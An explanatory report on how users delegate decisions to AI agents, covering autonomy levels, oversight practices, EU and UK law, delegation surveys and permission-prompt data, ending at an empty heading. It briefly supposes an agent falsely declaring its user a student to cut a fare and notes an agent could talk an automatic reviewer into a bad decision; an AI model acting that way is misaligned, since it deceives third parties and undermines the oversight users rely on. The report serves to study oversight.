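# User control over decisions delegated to AI: choosing between full delegation and transparency while keeping meaningful oversight

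## What does a user hand over to an AI agent, and what counts as overseeing it?

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that uses tools such as email, a web browser, files or a payment account to reach a goal a user has set. An agent can book a hotel, for example, while a chatbot can only recommend one. Delegation means giving an agent the authority to decide or act, whether for one action, one task or a whole class of actions such as answering routine email. User control concerns how people set the limits of that authority, how much they can see of what the agent does with it, and whether they can still catch and correct a bad decision. Designers of agent products, researchers in human-computer interaction and legislators have all worked on this problem, often using different terms.

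Suppose a user is invited to a friend's wedding in Lisbon on a Saturday. She connects an agent to her inbox, calendar, browser and saved bank card, and asks it to get her there and home by Monday for under £700 and deal with the emails. The agent reads the invitation, compares flights, chooses one, reserves a hotel, writes to the hotel about a late arrival, tells the couple she is coming, and pays. Most of these steps involve a choice her instructions didn't settle. If the cheapest flight is non-refundable and lands at ten on Friday night, the agent might buy it on the assumption that only the ceremony matters, although a message lower in the thread invites close friends to dinner on Friday at seven. The trip would get her to the wedding within budget, but she would have refused that flight.

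A user can keep or give up each of four things separately. The first is the work of searching, comparing, writing and filling in forms. The second is being consulted, which means the agent asks for her preferences or knowledge before it settles something. The third is seeing what happened through a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps, reasons and results. The fourth is the final say, which is the power to refuse, change or undo what the agent has chosen.

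A user can have one of these without the others. If the agent fills the basket and she presses the payment button, she has delegated all the work but kept the final say. If it asks whether she prefers mornings or evenings and then buys without her approval, it has consulted her but made the decision itself. A live log on her phone could show her every step without letting her stop any of them. She can also have the final say without the information she needs. A permission prompt halts the agent until she allows or refuses one action, but a prompt to approve a £212 payment to an airline may omit that the fare is non-refundable.

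"How much automation do you want?" is therefore a poor question to ask users, because one setting would have to change all four at once. Under full delegation, where the agent acts without asking about individual actions, the user loses the chance to refuse each action beforehand but can still keep the trace and the power to cancel the hotel the next morning.

### Five roles for the user

Engineers faced this difficulty long before language models. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, studying remotely operated undersea vehicles at MIT, ranked automation in ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the human. The lower levels differ in how many options the computer offers. Around the middle, the human approves or vetoes the computer's choice, and the top levels differ mainly in whether the computer reports what it did. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman,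 Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a model in which a designer could set the degree of automation separately for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) keep a ranking but base it on the user's role. They define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a choice developers make, separate from the agent's capability. They illustrate this with an agent asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, keeping the model, tools, computer and request the same while varying only the user's part in the job, which gives five roles.

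| User's role | Who does the work | When the agent turns to the user | What the user can change | Controls the role requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (level 1) | The user plans and leads; the agent helps | Before it acts | Everything | Planning in the user's hands; the user invokes or approves each action |
| Collaborator (level 2) | Both, often in parallel | Frequently | The plan and the agent's work, which the user can take over | Transfer of control in both directions; a shared view of progress |
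| Consultant (level 3) | Mostly the agent | When it needs expertise or preferences | The direction, by pausing the agent and requesting changes | Ways to give rich feedback, beyond a simple approval |
| Approver (level 4) | The agent | When it cannot proceed, or before consequential actions | Whether those actions go ahead | Approval requests for consequential actions; conditions for asking that the user can adjust |
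| Observer (level 5) | The agent | Never | Nothing, short of shutting the agent down | An emergency off switch |

When planning the Lisbon trip, an operator looks for flights herself and has the agent summarise the fare rules. A collaborator might choose the flight while the agent writes to hotels, and she can take over the browser halfway through a booking. A consultant can pause the agent and tell it to redo something, but the product may not let her take over and do it herself.

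The step from consultant to approver matters a good deal. The user still takes part in the decision, but the agent no longer asks the open questions that can draw out facts it is missing. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the level 3 agent asks what the user wants from the final report, while the level 4 agent picks a format and asks for confirmation. In the flight case, the agent asks the consultant what she needs to be in Lisbon for, and she is likely to mention the dinner. The approver sees "Friday, arriving 22:00, £212" and has to spot the problem unaided.

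The table also supports the complaint about single dials. The user can see something at every level, and even the observer has activity logs, but the power to change things shrinks gradually until level 4 and then almost disappears. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a place for it mainly in closed test environments and where human intervention would demonstrably worsen the result. They recommend the operator's role for high-stakes expert work and the approver's for tasks with many small, low-stakes decisions. By that advice, the Lisbon user would want to switch roles within one afternoon, acting as an approver for the hotel emails, a consultant for the flight, and perhaps an operator for anything that involves her passport.

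A user hands over agency as well as autonomy. Feng and colleagues distinguish the two, defining agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on the tools an agent can reach. A program that checks fares every hour for a month and can do nothing else has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has access to the user's payment card and inbox but stops before each step has high agency and low autonomy. The user can therefore limit the damage from a bad decision by withholding the card, without having the agent check in more often.

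The autonomy levels that Feng and colleagues describe are only loosely tied to user control. In discussing corporate safety frameworks, they observe that if a level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to do what a level 5 agent does alone, the two carry similar risks. An approval step is only as useful as the attention the user gives it, and they list rubber-stamping among the open problems of the approver's role. They also propose measuring autonomy by the least user involvement an agent needs to pass a set of tasks. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that autonomy is independent of capability, since a capable agent would pass without help and be rated level 5 unless its designers had built it to stop and wait for an answer. The test would measure how much the agent needs its user, which is different from how much control the user has over it.

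### When oversight happens

A user's role does not determine when she oversees an agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. The researchers and 12 of the participants work at Microsoft, which sells such agents. Most participants were heavy users, 12 of them daily. The researchers identified four forms of oversight work: control in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and review afterwards. They caution that this scheme partly reflects the interview questions, which asked explicitly what people did before, during and after an agent's run.

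Users exercise control in advance through what they set up before typing a request, such as settings that limit the agent's freedom, lists of things it must never delete, and files of background instructions. One developer called the instruction file the most important asset. Others kept the defaults. Several felt they had little control over what the agent did, and one thought another team had chosen the model. For the wedding trip, the user could set a spending cap or a standing rule (an instruction that covers a whole class of actions) that the agent must ask before buying anything non-refundable.

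In joint planning, the user and the agent draft a plan, the user corrects it, and together they divide the work into pieces small enough to check. One participant had learned from bad experience not to delegate everything, because the agent would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide the same question differently elsewhere. Joint planning can still miss things, because people leave out what seems obvious to them and do not always know in advance how much guidance an agent needs. The Friday dinner is an example of such an omission. A one-line plan that included the arrival time might have exposed the mistake before any payment was made.

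Live monitoring, the most obvious form of oversight, was rare. Most participants never set out to read an agent's reasoning while it worked, and the few who looked mostly skimmed. They noticed problems through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Intervening was unreliable. One developer found that correcting an agent did not get it back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that people did not watch because they had delegated small, quick tasks. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group with long tasks.

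Participants talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards, when they read its changes file by file, ran tests and asked for fixes. How closely they checked depended on the stakes. One participant read and approved every line that went into a shared system, while another was content to let an agent run unchecked on a prototype. Reviewing is tiring because code written by somebody else takes longer to follow, and because each fix calls for another full review in case the agent has altered something unrelated.

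So people took shortcuts when checking the agent's work. They assumed it had kept to the agreed plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed, and trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought the lines "looked legit", but he may not have known enough Go to recognise an error.

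The study covered seventeen heavy users at mostly well-funded firms, so it cannot show how common any of this is, as its authors acknowledge. They expect less experienced users to struggle more, which is reasonable, but they did not measure it. A bigger problem with applying the findings to booking a trip is that mistakes in software are unusually easy to undo. A developer who finds a mistake in review can often restore the previous version before anyone depends on the new one. The wedding guest who opens the trace on Thursday and finds that the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket cannot get the money back. When actions are hard to undo, reviewing them afterwards is much less useful, and users have to rely on control in advance and planning.

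### A test for meaningful oversight

None of these activities guarantees that a bad decision will be caught. A person can hold the approver's role, read the plan, glance at the log and still let the Friday flight through. Oversight is meaningful only when the person can notice a bad decision, can understand it, and has both the authority and the time to change or stop it.

The user can notice the relevant fact only if it reaches her while she is paying attention. The arrival time has to appear somewhere she looks and stand out from the thirty harmless things she has already approved. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention from answering many prompts, makes it easier to miss. If she passes the checking to an automatic reviewer, a second model that vets the agent's actions, what she can notice depends on what the reviewer sends her.

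Understanding requires more than this. She may see "22:00" and see no problem with it, because the prompt does not show that the agent assumed the ceremony was her only engagement. The Go developer met the first condition as well as anyone could and may still not have understood.

A user has authority over an agent when her refusal takes effect and she can change the particular thing that is wrong. An off switch gives her crude authority. For example, the observer in the five-role scheme can cancel the whole trip but cannot change the flight.

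Time is the easiest condition to overlook because it depends on circumstances outside the product. If the hotel offers free cancellation, she has days to find a mistake. With the non-refundable fare, she has no time after the payment goes through, and very little before it if the airline holds the price for ten minutes while she is in a meeting. The same agent with the same settings can pass the test for the hotel and fail it for the flight. Even if she finds the message "Your trip is booked!" reassuring, it fails both the understanding and time conditions for the flight.

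Nobody catches every error, so the question is how thorough oversight should be. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe their participants' shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. They also expect this good-enough supervision to conflict with laws that are making human oversight compulsory.

### The legal versions

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed provision. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, meaning certain safety-related products and sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.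 Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. These requirements all apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

The Act plainly covers noticing, understanding and authority. It does not name time, which has to fall under the general requirement that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. That rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

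Article 14 requires that oversight be possible. Whether it happens depends on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds this division of responsibility unbalanced, and argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. The objection has merit, because an overseer who understands automation bias may still have too many cases to review each one properly.

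These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation available on EUR-Lex, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Its stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The European Commission's timeline for the Act gives the same dates.

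Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Because of the word "solely", an organisation might hope to avoid the restriction by having a clerk click "confirm", but regulators ruled this out early. According to a summary by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, of its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board, reviewers must check a system's recommendation and not routinely apply it, weigh and interpret it, and have the "authority and competence" to go against it.

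Section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. If such a decision is also significant and uses personal data, the organisation must inform the person, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention. The section does not define "meaningful", but it requires decision-makers to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and it lets the Secretary of State specify by regulation which cases count as having meaningful human involvement.

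The same section contains a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An unread permission prompt would probably be enough to stop a decision from counting as entirely automated under that test, but it should not be enough under the "meaningful" wording.

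Of these texts, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* comes closest to the four-part test. Its critical question is whether a human has the authority, discretion and competence to alter a decision, and can exercise real influence over it before it takes effect. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, on automated decision-making (ADM), separates human involvement, which happens while a decision is being made, from human intervention, a review that a person can request afterwards. Reading the trace after the airline has been paid would resemble intervention.

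*Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) presents the ICO's detailed guidance on the new provisions, dated 31 March, as a consultation draft. The law firm Burges Salmon gives the consultation's closing date as 29 May in *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*. In *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*, Edwin Coe expected a final version later in 2026, ahead of a statutory code of practice.

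The AI Act requires organisations to provide human participation, while the data-protection rules exempt them from the special safeguards for automated decisions if they can show that human involvement is meaningful. This exemption gives organisations a motive to overstate how much their reviewers do and how much power they have, so it is important that regulators examine what reviewers can actually change.

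### Whom the rules bind

Little of this law applies to the Lisbon traveller. The AI Act's definition of a deployer, which the German technology association VDE quotes in its overview of the rules, excludes anyone who uses an AI system "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". Article 26 therefore places no duty on her to supervise her agent. Article 14 binds providers only for high-risk systems, and booking a private trip is not among the uses listed in Annex III.

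The UK provisions don't cover her either, but for a different reason. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) describes automated decision-making as using personal information to make a significant decision about someone by solely automated means, and the guidance addresses the organisations that do this. When her agent picks a flight, it decides on her behalf and at her request, which is hardly the kind of decision those articles are meant to cover.

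Rights over automated decisions may still apply to the companies an agent deals with. The ICO gives the example of an insurer that infers how safely people drive from their social media posts and bases their premiums on the resulting score. If an agent booking a trip buys travel insurance from a company that sets prices in a similar way, with no meaningful human involvement and a significant enough effect on the traveller, she may have rights against the insurer, but these would not extend to the agent that chose the policy.

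An employer that uses an agent to screen job applicants is delegating decisions about other people, and Edwin Coe calls CV screening a textbook case of automated decision-making. The UK safeguards already apply if the decisions are significant and made without meaningful human involvement. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require an employer that deploys such a system in the EU to have a competent person oversee it.

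These provisions give no comparable protection to a private user who chooses between "ask me every time" and "just do it". The company that makes the agent decides which settings exist, what she sees before answering a prompt, and whether she can still cancel a flight the agent has booked.

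## How much of a decision do people want to hand over?

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults who had already used AI how much of an activity they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount"). The researchers wrote 45 one-line scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, each describing an activity such as finding and booking flights, hotels and transit. Each respondent rated one randomly chosen scenario per area, which gave 2,601 ratings.

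Most answers favored handing over part of a decision. Just over half were "a moderate amount" or "a lot", while 15.0% were for the entire amount and 16.0% were for none.

| Area of life | Two of its five scenarios | Average answer (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels; making a packing list | 2.40 |
| Communication | Drafting messages; scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | Studying; coding | 2.26 |
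| Household | Finding recipes; checking the home for hazards | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Managing subscriptions; budgeting | 2.07 |
| Workplace | Preparing expense claims; reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Looking into symptoms; tracking medication | 1.95 |
| Creative work | Writing; editing video | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Journaling; finding ways to cope with stress | 1.51 |

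Ratings for mental health differed most from the rest. Respondents wanted no AI involvement in 31.8% of those ratings, compared with 10.4% for travel, while the average ratings for the other eight areas were within half a step of one another. Respondents were more divided on personal finance than its average suggests, with 17.0% willing to hand over everything and 18.7% nothing. Both shares were higher than in the survey as a whole.

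The wedding guest who has an agent book her Lisbon trip and answer her email is therefore delegating in the two areas where people are most willing to do so. This supports her choice less than it seems to, because the travel score also covers packing lists, restaurant tips and chasing lost luggage. A respondent who rated a packing list gave no view on letting an agent spend £212. Scenarios averaged fewer than 60 ratings each, too few for Wheeler and colleagues to compare single tasks on this measure.

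### What goes with a wish to delegate

Wheeler and colleagues tested what predicted the answers using a regression that accounts for each person having answered nine times. Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor. With the other factors held constant, one extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with almost half a step more delegation (0.47). People also wanted to delegate more if they had already used AI for the activity (0.16 of a step) or expected it to save them money (0.07 per point). They wanted to delegate less if they worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling (0.08 per point). Between the bottom and top of the scale, the answer differs by nearly two steps for trust and by about a third of a step each for savings and lost fulfilment.

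Trust in the agent predicted delegation, but respondents rated their trust after saying how much they would delegate, so some may have chosen a trust score to match. Wanting the AI to take the lead in a joint effort also predicted delegation, but the two questions measure nearly the same thing.

More surprisingly, concern about personal data had no independent relationship with delegation, though it was highest for mental health and personal finance. Wheeler and colleagues take this to mean that privacy is one consideration among several, not a veto. Privacy concern may also reduce delegation by lowering trust. Somebody who expects an agent to leak her bank details will presumably trust it less, and the effect would then appear in the regression as an effect of trust.

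Respondents would pay little for an automated version of a task. The median was $10 once or $5 a month, and nearly three in ten would pay nothing. Travel and mental health had the same one-off median, $5, although they are at opposite ends of the table. Trust helped predict whether people would pay at all, and expected savings also predicted how much they would pay.

About 54% of the participants used language models at least daily. By comparison, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that 24% of US adults used chatbots every day and about half never used them. Participants who had used AI for a task tended to want to delegate more of it, so the averages in the table are probably too high for the general public.

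### What people ask for in their own words

Respondents who wanted any AI involvement described how the system should do the task. Of the 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% described an AI that would help, suggest or work alongside the person, and 48.0% described one that would carry the task out. About a quarter included both. Only 8.8% explicitly reserved review, approval or the final say for the person, and 3.3% included a request for sources, reasons or confirmation that something had been done. One person wanted the agent to find free appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another wanted proof that it had cancelled a subscription.

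How much people wanted to hand over depended heavily on the task. They asked the agent to carry out the work in 76.8% of answers for the appointment scenario and 70.4% for translation. For support during emotional distress, they asked for help or company in the task in 91.9% of answers, and one respondent wanted "a sounding board".

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that participants often favoured "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while people keep authority over the decisions that matter. The quotations support this conclusion better than the count does, since fewer than one answer in eleven stated such a boundary. The overlap between helping and doing doesn't show that participants wanted one either, because an agent can brainstorm with its user and still send the email without asking.

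Even so, 8.8% almost certainly understates how many people want oversight. The survey asked how the AI should perform the task, so people would naturally describe the AI's part in it. A person who asks for restaurant suggestions obviously means to choose the restaurant, so many of the 66.2% kept the final say without mentioning it. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also left out of their plans whatever seemed obvious to them. The survey respondents, who faced the same set of questions nine times in half an hour, had even less reason to spell things out.

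The count also leaves out people who wanted no AI involvement, and so kept the whole decision, because the survey never showed them this question. Adding their 16% of ratings to the answers that expressly reserved control brings the total to more than a fifth. One researcher coded the answers, discussing ambiguous cases with colleagues, and a second independent coder might have disagreed about which answers reserved control "explicitly".

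Requests for a trace may be even rarer, because people who have never had an agent report a cancellation that didn't happen have no reason to ask for proof.

People respond much more strongly when surveys mention oversight. In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) asked 3,488 US adults about medical and administrative tasks that AI could do alone or with human review. Respondents were generally open to AI but largely rejected it without human oversight. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), eight in ten respondents wanted AI kept under human control.

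Those figures probably err in the other direction, because agreeing that a human should check takes no effort. In a hospital, that human is presumably a clinician, but the Lisbon traveller would have to do the checking herself. A better question would include the effort involved, such as whether she would read twelve confirmations to avoid one bad flight.

### Work tasks and the wish for control

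Workers have similar views about their own jobs. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,500 US workers on 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations. Workers rated only tasks they knew, and considered job security and enjoyment before answering. The average rating favoured automation for 46.1% of tasks, but mostly by a little, and only about 7% of tasks averaged four or more out of five. Among answers that leaned towards automation, the most common reason was to free time for more valuable work, chosen in 69% of cases.

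Workers were more likely to want a task automated if they enjoyed it less and were less afraid of losing their job, though both correlations were weak. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automating only 17.1% of tasks. One respondent wanted help with the tedious parts of the workflow but added, "No content creation." Wheeler and colleagues' finding about lost fulfilment is consistent with this, and suggests that a more capable agent will not always be more welcome.

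Shao and colleagues also compared workers' views with those of 52 AI experts on a five-level scale, from no human involvement to continuous human involvement. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers preferred more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks. The two groups agreed on 26.9%, and on the remaining tasks, roughly a quarter, the experts saw a greater need for human involvement than the workers did.

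The 47.5% may reflect doubts about AI's ability rather than a wish for control beyond practical need, because the question asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed" to complete the task effectively. A worker who answered "considerable" may have thought the AI would get the job wrong without her. Among those who expressed concern, doubts about accuracy and reliability were the most common worry, at 45%. Part of the gap is therefore a disagreement about what AI can do. That part can shrink as people see better systems, but better systems give people no reason to stop wanting to keep work they enjoy. The experts gave their ratings in the first half of 2025, and agents have improved so much since then that the ratings are a poor guide to what is feasible now.

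Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (September 2025) reports that about six in ten US adults would like more control over how AI is used in their lives, while 73% would let it help at least a little with everyday activities. A summary of the survey by the website New Space Economy (2025) puts the share wanting more control at 61%, up from 55% in 2024. It also reports that 17% are comfortable with the control they have, and that 57% felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives.

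These answers cover much more than how an agent is set up. A person may want more control because an insurer scores her driving or because a search engine puts an AI summary above the results she wanted. The Pew figures show that many people feel they have had no say, but someone who feels that way may still be willing to let an agent book a hotel.

### What experienced users do

When Anthropic collected data on how people used Claude Code, its programming agent, the agent asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which removes all manual approval, in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

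More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops. Four explanations could explain this pattern, and more than one may be true.

Anthropic describes the growth in auto-approval as a steady accumulation of trust. The gradual increase fits that explanation, as does Wheeler and colleagues' finding that people delegate more when they trust the agent and when they have used AI for the same task before. But the logs record clicks and don't measure trust, and growing trust alone would also lead us to expect fewer interruptions.

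Anthropic adds that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Newcomers approve each step in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is partly because a user who has turned off permission prompts can no longer refuse an action at the prompt, so interrupting is the main way left to object. Measuring whether experienced users intervene more overall would require counting both refusals and interruptions for each group.

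Users also interrupt for different reasons. Anthropic had its own model classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which matches Dhanorkar and colleagues' study, where some developers noticed trouble because a run was unusually long. In 7%, the user had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input whatever the style of supervision.

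People who hand decisions to an AI may be doing so to escape permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that constant requests lead to approval fatigue, and that some users turn the prompts off altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. Someone who turns them off at the start has decided before seeing any of the agent's work on that task. The same users accepted nearly every individual prompt but rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they had not lost interest in making decisions. However, Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing prompts with an automatic reviewer, so it had a reason to stress how tiresome prompts are.

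Trust and irritation would both build up with use, so either could explain the rise in full auto-approval. The February figures are observational and don't separate the two. An experiment could do so by giving some users far fewer prompts and checking whether they still moved to full auto-approval.

The remaining possibility is that the users with the most sessions were different from the start. Anthropic's chart on auto-approval, published on 18 February 2026, covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These users may have wanted an independent agent from their first week, while others who disliked the product may have already left. The chart pools everyone who reached a given number of sessions. Following the same people from their first session would show how much of the rise comes from individuals changing their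 behaviour.

Later data make this explanation more plausible. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, finds that each instruction from an expert led the agent to take about twelve actions, compared with five for a novice. Expertise still made a difference when the analysis controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model. Claude judged expertise from the transcripts, and the term here means command of the task, not practice with the tool. But if experts are more common among heavy users, their expertise explains some of the apparent effect of experience.

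The safest conclusion is that heavy users of this coding agent approve fewer actions one by one but still intervene. Weariness with prompts explains the drop in approvals at least as well as trust does. The study has no count of the errors these users missed, so we don't know whether they catch more bad decisions than newcomers. The pattern may also not carry over from software to buying flights.

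The usage figures are also consistent with what people say in surveys. A programmer can use full auto-approval and still decide what to build, so its use in 40% of sessions is compatible with Wheeler and colleagues' finding that respondents would hand over an entire task in only 15% of ratings. In the later Anthropic study, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. On the Lisbon trip, the equivalent would be for the agent to fill in the forms while the traveller decides when she needs to arrive.

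### Two motives that complicate the answer

The argument so far has assumed that people want control to get a better result, but they may also want a very small amount of it for its own sake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms humans. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they had participants predict students' test scores for money, using either their own judgement or a statistical model they knew to be imperfect. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts.

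People who could change a forecast by only a couple of percentile points accepted the model about as readily as those who could change it more. Participants who could make changes were also more satisfied with the process and more inclined to believe that the model forecast better than they did. Because the model did forecast better than most people, accepting it improved their results.

That is good news where the algorithm deserves to be accepted, but more worrying for oversight, since a token control can win people over without giving them any real power to fix a mistake. A travel agent that let the wedding guest move her flight by an hour either way might leave her feeling that she had chosen it, even though she would still miss the dinner. When people say they want some control over a decision, a designer has to find out whether the control on offer could change the outcome they care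 about.

Some people prefer to avoid the details of a decision because they find them embarrassing. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues used a standard test of cheating in which participants report the result of a die roll and earn more for higher numbers. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine, and the experimenters varied how these participants instructed it.

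| How the participant reported the roll | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported it personally | About 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the machine (if the die shows this, report that) | About 75% |
| Chose the example data from which the machine would learn | About half |
| Set a goal on a dial between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

Participants were less honest when their instructions to the machine were less specific. To cheat by writing rules, a participant had to tell the machine, for example, to report a six when the die showed a two. With the dial, she only had to choose a setting closer to profit, and the machine determined how to misreport the roll. Köbis and colleagues argue that such delegation creates a moral distance between people and the actions taken on their behalf.

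The dial may exaggerate the effect, because putting profit at one end of an official control may have suggested to participants that maximising it was legitimate. The stakes were also small, and nobody visibly lost out. But these limitations are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 75% and 16%, and most people instruct an agent in the same way, by giving it a goal without details.

Suppose the wedding guest tells her AI to find the lowest fare it can, and it finds a student discount and falsely ticks the box that says she is a student. She would probably never have told it to lie. If a survey then asked how much of the booking she wanted to handle herself, she might well answer "none", partly because she would rather not know about the box.

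## Does approving each action keep the user in control?

If the Lisbon traveller's agent had needed her permission before submitting the airline's form, she might have seen the ticked student box and refused. This is the argument for permission prompts, which stop the agent from doing anything consequential until a person allows it. A prompt partly meets two of the four conditions for meaningful oversight. It gives her authority, because a refusal stops the action, and time, because the agent waits for her answer. To meet the other two, she still has to notice the problem and understand it.

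### What a permission prompt assumes

Most of the evidence on approval prompts comes from coding agents. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows a typical prompt, in which the agent asks to run a shell command (a line of text that makes the computer run a program). The prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite") and the command itself. The user can allow the command, allow it and stop further prompts for similar commands, allow it and pass later checks to an automatic reviewer, or refuse. Claude Code doesn't ask before running many commands that only read files.

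Three of the four options let the command run, and two of those also reduce future prompts. When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code normally saves the choice and applies it to later sessions in the same project, so a user who only meant to get past one interruption can end up creating a standing rule.

The design assumes that the user reads the prompt, knows what the command does and can judge how it would affect her, such as whether she has other copies of the files it deletes. The description makes reading easier, but the agent writes it. Anthropic removes these descriptions and the agent's other prose from what its automatic reviewer sees, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. The user still sees the description and may rely on it.

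### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic article. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, analysed one week of interactive sessions in the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as editing a file), and users approved 97.1% of the requests. They therefore refused about one request in 35, or one tool call in 220. Both companies published their figures while promoting an automatic reviewer, and Kiro's reviewer currently uses an Anthropic model, so the two sources are not independent.

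A high approval rate can't prove that users approve by reflex, though Anthropic interprets its 97% rate as a sign that many do, and it may well be right. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, nearly the same as the 100% approved by someone who never looked.

| How a person answers 1,000 prompts, one of them dangerous | Refusals | Approval rate | Chance of stopping the dangerous action |
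|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only the dangerous action | 1 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses 30 prompts at random | 30 | 97% | 3% |
| Refuses the dangerous action and 29 safe but unwanted ones | 30 | 97% | 100% |

Two people could each refuse 30 prompts, matching the rate Anthropic reports, even if one would almost always miss the dangerous action and the other would always stop it. To tell them apart, we would need to know which prompts each person refused.

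The figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration, but if dangerous prompts are anywhere near that rare, finding them takes a lot of reading. At that rate, a user who spends ten seconds on each prompt would read for nearly three hours to find one dangerous action. Skimming may be reasonable on any given day, even if she eventually loses a folder of photographs because of it.

Users' settings are better evidence that they are tired of prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which permits almost anything because it runs any script the agent gives it. It's unclear whether these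 are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written rules, so the share of users with a practically unlimited rule could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly half.

In Kiro's sample, users started 13.4% of sessions with all approvals switched off. Commands that a user has allowed in advance don't produce a prompt either, so the 97% approval rate covers only the decisions that users still make one at a time.

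### A planted dangerous command

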